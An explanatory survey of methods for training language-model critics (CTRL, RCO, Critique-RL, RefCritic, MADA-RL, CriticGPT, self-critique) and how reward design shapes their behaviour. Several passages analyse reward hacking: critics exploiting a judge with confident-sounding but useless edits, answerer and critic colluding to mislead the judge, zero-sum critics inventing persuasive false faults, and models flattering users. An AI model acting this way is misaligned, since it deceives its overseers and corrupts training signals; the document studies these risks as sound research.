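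The answerer and the critic both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight programming model. Xie and colleagues first ran the answerer's programs and gave the model hints based on the results, such as the error message from a failed test, to help it write critiques. They then trained the critic to write the same critiques without the hints, and afterward trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The table shows results after one revision on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, as percentages of all programs.

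| Critic | Correct after revision | Wrong programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| The untrained model itself | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| CTRL, before reinforcement learning | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

CTRL's critic fixed about as many programs as GPT-4o did but broke fewer than half as many. After five rounds of critique and revision, 16.24% of the programs were correct, about twice the original share. One revision helped less on two easier benchmarks, raising the share of correct programs from 30.5% to 33.2% on LiveCodeBench and from 77.8% to 78.8% on MBPP+.

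The critic could also help a stronger answerer. When GPT-4o wrote the programs, one revision raised its CodeContests score from 20.6% to 23.0%. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o scored higher with the untrained critic (35.4%) than with the trained one (33.4%), so the benefit of training a critic with one answerer did not always carry over to another.

Xie and colleagues also measured how well the critic could tell working programs from failing ones. Its macro-F1 rose from 61.2 to 68.6 when it learned from the critiques written with hints that revealed whether each program worked. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the critic for successful revisions, then improved its advice but raised its macro-F1 only to 69.1.

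Most writing can't be checked with tests, so *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model instead, in a method called RCO. For each critique, the answerer writes five revisions. The judge compares each revision with the original answer twice, swapping their order to cancel any preference for the one it reads first. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the critic's reward is the average over the ten comparisons. For example, seven wins, two ties and one loss would give a reward of 0.8.

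RCO also directly compares two of the rewards in the opening table, which is rare. Yu and colleagues trained a second set of critics from the same five models, using the judge's choices between pairs of critiques. They tested all the critics on dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code. The figures are the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the revised answer, counting ties as half.

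| Critic | Untrained | Trained on preferred critiques | Trained with RCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

RCO did better with every model, by 4.6 to 11.4 points. The comparison somewhat favours RCO, because the test measures almost the same thing as its training reward, but with a different judge. The two methods also used different training algorithms, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. But Yu and colleagues report that RCO also led to more accurate revisions on ten benchmarks with known answers or tests, which a critic could not achieve just by matching a judge's preferences.

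A critic trained with RCO gains nothing from getting an answer rejected, which removes the main incentive for critic gaming, but it can still exploit the judge. If an answer is already as good as it can be, honest approval usually leads to a tie and earns about 0.5. The critic earns more by suggesting a change that the judge likes, such as a more confident tone, even if the change doesn't improve the answer. The answerer and the critic would then mislead the judge together, which is the danger of shared rewards.

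### Timid and aggressive critics

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what critics learn when their reward depends on revisions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to critique solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and compared three versions of the reward.

| Original answer → revised answer | Final correctness | Change in correctness | Correction bonus |
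|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Critics rewarded for final correctness or for the change in correctness became better at leaving correct answers alone but hardly improved at getting wrong ones fixed. Critics trained with the correction bonus got more wrong answers fixed but kept causing the answerer to spoil correct ones. With all three rewards, revised answers were less accurate than Xi and colleagues had hoped.

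It makes sense that the first two rewards led to the same behaviour. They differ only by whether the original answer was correct, which the critic can't influence, so they push the critic in the same direction on average.

A simple calculation shows why the correction bonus is different. Suppose the critic believes that an answer is wrong with probability *p*. It can endorse the answer, which leaves it unchanged, or urge a change. Urging a change fixes a wrong answer with probability *f* and spoils a correct one with probability *b*. If the reward is final correctness, urging a change pays when

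p > b / (f + b)

With the correction bonus, spoiling a correct answer costs only 0.2, so urging a change pays when

p > 0.2b / (f + 0.2b)

If *f* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.3, the critic should urge a change when the answer is more than 60% likely to be wrong under the first reward, but more than 23% likely under the second. The choice of reward matters most when the critic is unsure, since a critic that could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones would do well under either.

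None of the three rewards taught the critics to do this. As training went on, the critics became better at judging either correct answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind. Xi and colleagues suggest this happens because the reward depends on the answerer's revision and ignores the critic's verdict. In the example, a critic that spots a wrong answer still gets no reward 80% of the time, because the answerer fails to fix it. A critic that misses the error gets no reward either, so the two are often rewarded the same.

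Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. In the second, it earns

r_revision + 0.2 · r_verdict

where r_revision is 1 if the revised answer is correct and r_verdict is the reward from the first stage. A penalty also discourages the critic from drifting away from the model that the first stage produced. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of mathematics problems. "CTRL" here means a critic that Xi and colleagues trained for comparison using CTRL's type of reward.

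| Critic | MATH: answers correct | MATH: verdicts correct | GSM8K: answers correct | GSM8K: verdicts correct | AQuA: answers correct | AQuA: verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | 75.7% | – | 63.4% | – |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 83.4% | 65.0% | 71.7% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 90.4% | 65.8% | 78.1% |

Critique-RL's average gain over having no critic was 9.02 percentage points, compared with 5.1 points for CTRL. On two problem sets the critic had not trained on, Critique-RL's average gain was 5.70 points. Part of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. A critic that had only learned to imitate example critiques raised accuracy to 51.8% on MATH, although it lowered accuracy to 59.5% on AQuA.

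Both stages contributed. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, the full method reached 48.6% on MATH. Accuracy fell to 47.6% without the first stage, to 45.9% without the second, and to 47.3% when the second stage omitted both the verdict reward and the penalty for drifting. These differences are modest, but the critic's verdicts also became less accurate in all three cases.

The two-stage reward discourages a critic from attacking correct answers, which a zero-sum reward encourages. But it needs the correct answer to every training problem, and its success depends on an answerer that can act on advice. Xi and colleagues first trained their answerer on 12,000 example revisions to make sure it could.

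### Rewarding a correct verdict

A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a useful critique. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic by imitation on about 10,000 examples and tested it on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Its verdicts were 80.6% accurate, compared with 51.8% when the untrained model judged its own answers. Yet its critiques raised the answerer's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning or gave vague advice that the answerer couldn't use.

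RefCritic then used reinforcement learning with a reward for the verdict and another for the revision:

R = R_verdict + λ · R_revision

R_verdict is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R_revision is the share of revised answers that are correct, but it counts only if the original answer was wrong and the critic judged it wrong. Tang and colleagues first set λ to 0, because generating revisions takes a lot of compute, and later raised it to 1.

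Accuracy after revision rose to 18.5% with the verdict reward alone and to 21.2% when the revision reward was added. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, accuracy rose from 49.1% without a critic to 55.1% with the verdict reward and 56.3% with both. On the 2024 exam, adding the revision reward slightly lowered that model's accuracy, from 73.5% to 72.8%. The revision reward seems to matter more when the answerer needs detailed help.

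The combined reward also biases the critic towards objecting. If a revision succeeds half the time and λ is 1, a correct objection earns 1.5 on average and a correct endorsement earns 1, so a critic that maximises its reward would object whenever it estimates the chance of an error at more than 40%. This bias is mild compared with that of a zero-sum reward, which gives the critic an incentive to object even when it estimates that chance at zero.

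Neither part of the reward depends on whether the critic's stated reasons are true. A critic that correctly rejects an answer but blames the wrong line still gets the full verdict reward. DeepSeek's proof verifier could do the same before its developers trained a second model to check the faults it listed.

A critic that knows the truth may also fail to persuade a judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify answers correctly, then trained another to convince their usual judge of the correct verdict. The second critic's reward was the share of votes for the answer if it was right, or against it if it was wrong. They kept the answerer fixed throughout.

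The critic that had to convince the judge improved slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely in response to critiques. The second problem would remove the learning signal. For example, if seven of the eight votes accept a wrong answer whatever the critic writes, every critique gets a reward of 0.125 and none has an advantage over the others.

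This result also raises the concern that if it is hard to make a judge accept a true objection, it may be easier for a zero-sum critic to learn to make a persuasive false one. Kenton and colleagues think this difficulty limits how much debate can achieve. However, they did not study the critiques themselves, and they caution against comparing the rewards in these runs with each other or with those in their main experiment.

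### Rewarding critics for beating the answerers

In *MADA-RL*, the critic solves the problem itself instead of naming errors. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, trained three answerers and three critics from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each critic reads all three answerers' solutions and then writes its own. Its advantage is

A = 2 · (R_correct − m) + R_length

where R_correct is 1 if the critic's solution is correct and 0 otherwise, *m* is the share of answerers that solved the problem, and R_length favours short solutions. The aim is to reward critics for correcting the answerers instead of repeating them.

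On five mathematics benchmarks, the trained models averaged 41.9%, compared with 39.9% for the original model playing all six roles. But critics trained without subtracting *m* averaged 41.1%, and Pulici and colleagues report that this 0.8-point difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.095).

Subtracting *m* probably did so little because the critic can't change *m*. Leaving length aside, the formula gives a correct critic +2 and a wrong one 0 if all the answerers fail, or 0 and −2 if they all succeed, so being correct is worth 2 either way. Subtracting *m* may make training more or less noisy, but it doesn't give the critic an extra incentive to correct the answerers.

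Pulici and colleagues also point out that their critics corrected the answerers' consensus on 19.6% of questions, more than any other model they tested. But the original model did so on 18.5% and another model on 19.3%, so this is weak evidence for the new reward. Running the method also takes a lot of compute, at nearly 34,000 tokens per question.

### A reward that depends on disagreement

Elasky and Nakasako let the critic agree with the answerer in their experiments, and they have proposed a mixed-sum reward for training. When the critic and the answerer disagree, the judge picks a winner, who gains what the other loses. When they agree, neither gets anything if they are right, and both lose if they are wrong.

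This gives the critic a reason to endorse correct answers. Suppose winning is worth +1 and losing −1. If the critic knows that an answer is right, endorsing it scores 0, so inventing a fault raises its expected reward only if the judge would believe it more than half the time. Under a zero-sum reward, inventing a fault helps the critic if it changes even one vote. The penalty for shared errors also discourages the critic from staying silent about a mistake.

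The main weakness of the mixed-sum reward is still the judge. If invented objections persuade the judge more than half the time, the critic's best strategy should be to object to everything, as it would be under a zero-sum reward. The penalty for shared errors also requires a way to identify wrong answers without relying on the judge, who may well accept a wrong answer that both players endorse. The mixed-sum reward would therefore suit tasks with known answers, or tasks where someone can check a sample afterwards. Elasky and Nakasako plan to test it in training alongside a zero-sum reward.

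### Rewarding critiques that readers prefer

OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF on people's ratings of its critiques. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug. The same contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code.

Inserting the bugs made the ratings more reliable. A contractor who has just hidden a bug can easily see whether a critique found it, but may struggle to check an obscure complaint about unfamiliar code. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed less about critiques of unaltered code, and that training on those ratings produced worse critics. But a critic that trains mostly on faulty code gets little practice in approving good code.

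OpenAI reported two versions of the project's best-known result. According to the paper's abstract, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) instead reports that trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. On code with inserted bugs, the paper reports that the model's critiques were preferred to human ones more than 80% of the time.

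CriticGPT also invented bugs. Longer critiques caught more real errors but contained more false ones and more trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable by generating many critiques for each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + k · number of passages criticised

A larger *k* favours critiques that raise more points. Suppose one critique scores 1.0 and raises two points, while another scores 0.7 and raises five. With *k* at 0.05, the first has the higher total, 1.10 against 0.95. With *k* at 0.2, the second does, 1.7 against 1.4. A developer can choose how many false alarms to tolerate by setting *k*, which is harder with a zero-sum critic because training pushes it towards whatever the judge believes.

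People working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. But OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about a bug that didn't exist.

A critic rewarded by readers doesn't need to get an answer rejected, so it has less reason to attack everything. But a critique can please readers without being useful. In the RCO experiments, training LLaMA-3-8B on the critiques a judge preferred made the resulting revisions worse. Readers also can't reward a critic for finding an error they don't recognise, and that problem grows as answers become harder to check.

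### Self-critique

The simplest alternative is to have a model assess its own answers. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to critique summaries, including the models' own, and found that the critiques helped people notice flaws they would have missed. They also compared how well the models could recognise flawed answers with how well they could explain the flaws. Even large models appeared to recognise flaws that they could not or did not explain.

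Self-critique without further training has had mixed results. In the CTRL experiments, it raised accuracy on CodeContests by half a point. After five rounds of self-critique, accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 29.6%, compared with 30.5% without revision. On MBPP+, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.0%. Xie and colleagues also found that self-critique led to smaller changes in the code than CTRL's critic did. In the *RefCritic* tests, self-critique improved the weaker model's accuracy by 0.1 points and the stronger model's by nearly 3 points in a preliminary test. More capable models may therefore benefit more from it.

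A judge's preferences can make self-critique look more useful. In the RCO experiments, GPT-4 gave answerers that revised their own answers a score of 72.6, where 50 would mean no preference for the revision. The tasks and models differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but a developer who relied on a judge alone could easily mistake a more polished answer for a more accurate one.

Self-critique can also improve the judge. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) introduces Critic-RM, a reward model that writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. To create training data, a language model wrote several critiques of each answer, each with a score. The researchers kept a pair of answers only if the one human raters preferred had the higher average score. They then had the same model summarise or rank the critiques,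 and trained Critic-RM on the best ones.

Critic-RM was 3.7% to 7.3% more accurate than standard reward models and language-model judges. It didn't need a stronger model to write the critiques, but it did rely on human preferences to filter them. The filter removes the pairs on which the model disagrees with people, which are the pairs most likely to reveal the model's mistakes. As a result, Critic-RM learns mainly from cases the model already judged correctly.

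Some developers use a model's own assessments as its training reward. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K2, released in 2025. For open-ended requests, the model compared its own answers in pairs using written criteria, and training reinforced the answers that won. Moonshot also kept training the critic on tasks with checkable answers, to keep its judgment accurate as the policy improved. To counter known tricks, some criteria barred answers from opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer was good. Moonshot acknowledged that the criteria might favour confident answers even when a question was ambiguous.

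Training the critic on checkable tasks partly grounds its judgments in correct answers, but the developer has to hope that the skill carries over to tasks that can't be checked. For example, a critic that can spot an error in algebra may still be a poor judge of an essay.

### Shared blind spots

A self-critic has little reason to bluff, because nothing rewards it for getting the answer rejected. Its main weakness is that it may not see its own errors. Suppose a model gets 20 out of 100 problems wrong, 8 through careless slips and 12 because it misunderstands a theorem. When it reviews its answers, it finds 6 of the slips and none of the other 12 errors, which is 30% of the total. Writing more critiques of each answer might expose the other 2 slips but would never raise the share above 40%. A critic that understood the theorem could do better, even if it was worse at finding slips.

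The damage is greater if the assessment is also the training reward. The model approves the 12 answers based on the misunderstanding, and training then makes similar answers more likely.

A single policy that plays both roles under a zero-sum reward has the same blind spots as a self-critic, but a different incentive. A self-critic gets no reward for reporting a possible flaw, whereas a zero-sum critic gets a higher reward if its objection lowers the answer's score. Saunders and colleagues found that models fail to report flaws they can recognise, and the zero-sum incentive could help with this.

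Kenton and colleagues used the same weights for both roles throughout their runs. The critic often conceded at first, but the zero-sum reward made it concede rarely.

CTRL shows a similar effect with a cooperative reward. Its critic started as the same model as the answerer, but after training it helped far more than self-critique had. A critic that starts with the answerer's blind spots can apparently overcome some of them if its reward comes from an external check, which in CTRL meant running the programs.

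### Missing comparisons

None of these projects trained the same answerer against a zero-sum critic and with a cooperative one. Kenton and colleagues came closest by training critics with both kinds of reward for the same type of mathematics problem. But they trained the answerer only in the zero-sum runs, so we can't tell from their results which critic would have improved the answerer more.

The published gains can't settle the question either. Critique-RL's 9-point gain and the 2-point gain from DeepMind's zero-sum critic come from different models, problems and baselines. Critique-RL compares revised answers with an answerer's first attempts, while DeepMind compares first attempts from two trained answerers.

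A fair test would give each critic the same answerer, judge and amount of computation. It would measure both the answerer's first attempts without a critic and its revised answers with one. It would also need an RLVR run, because most of the cooperative rewards use known answers, which a zero-sum critic with a judge doesn't use. If a cooperative critic did better, the RLVR run would help show whether the critic or the known answers caused the improvement.
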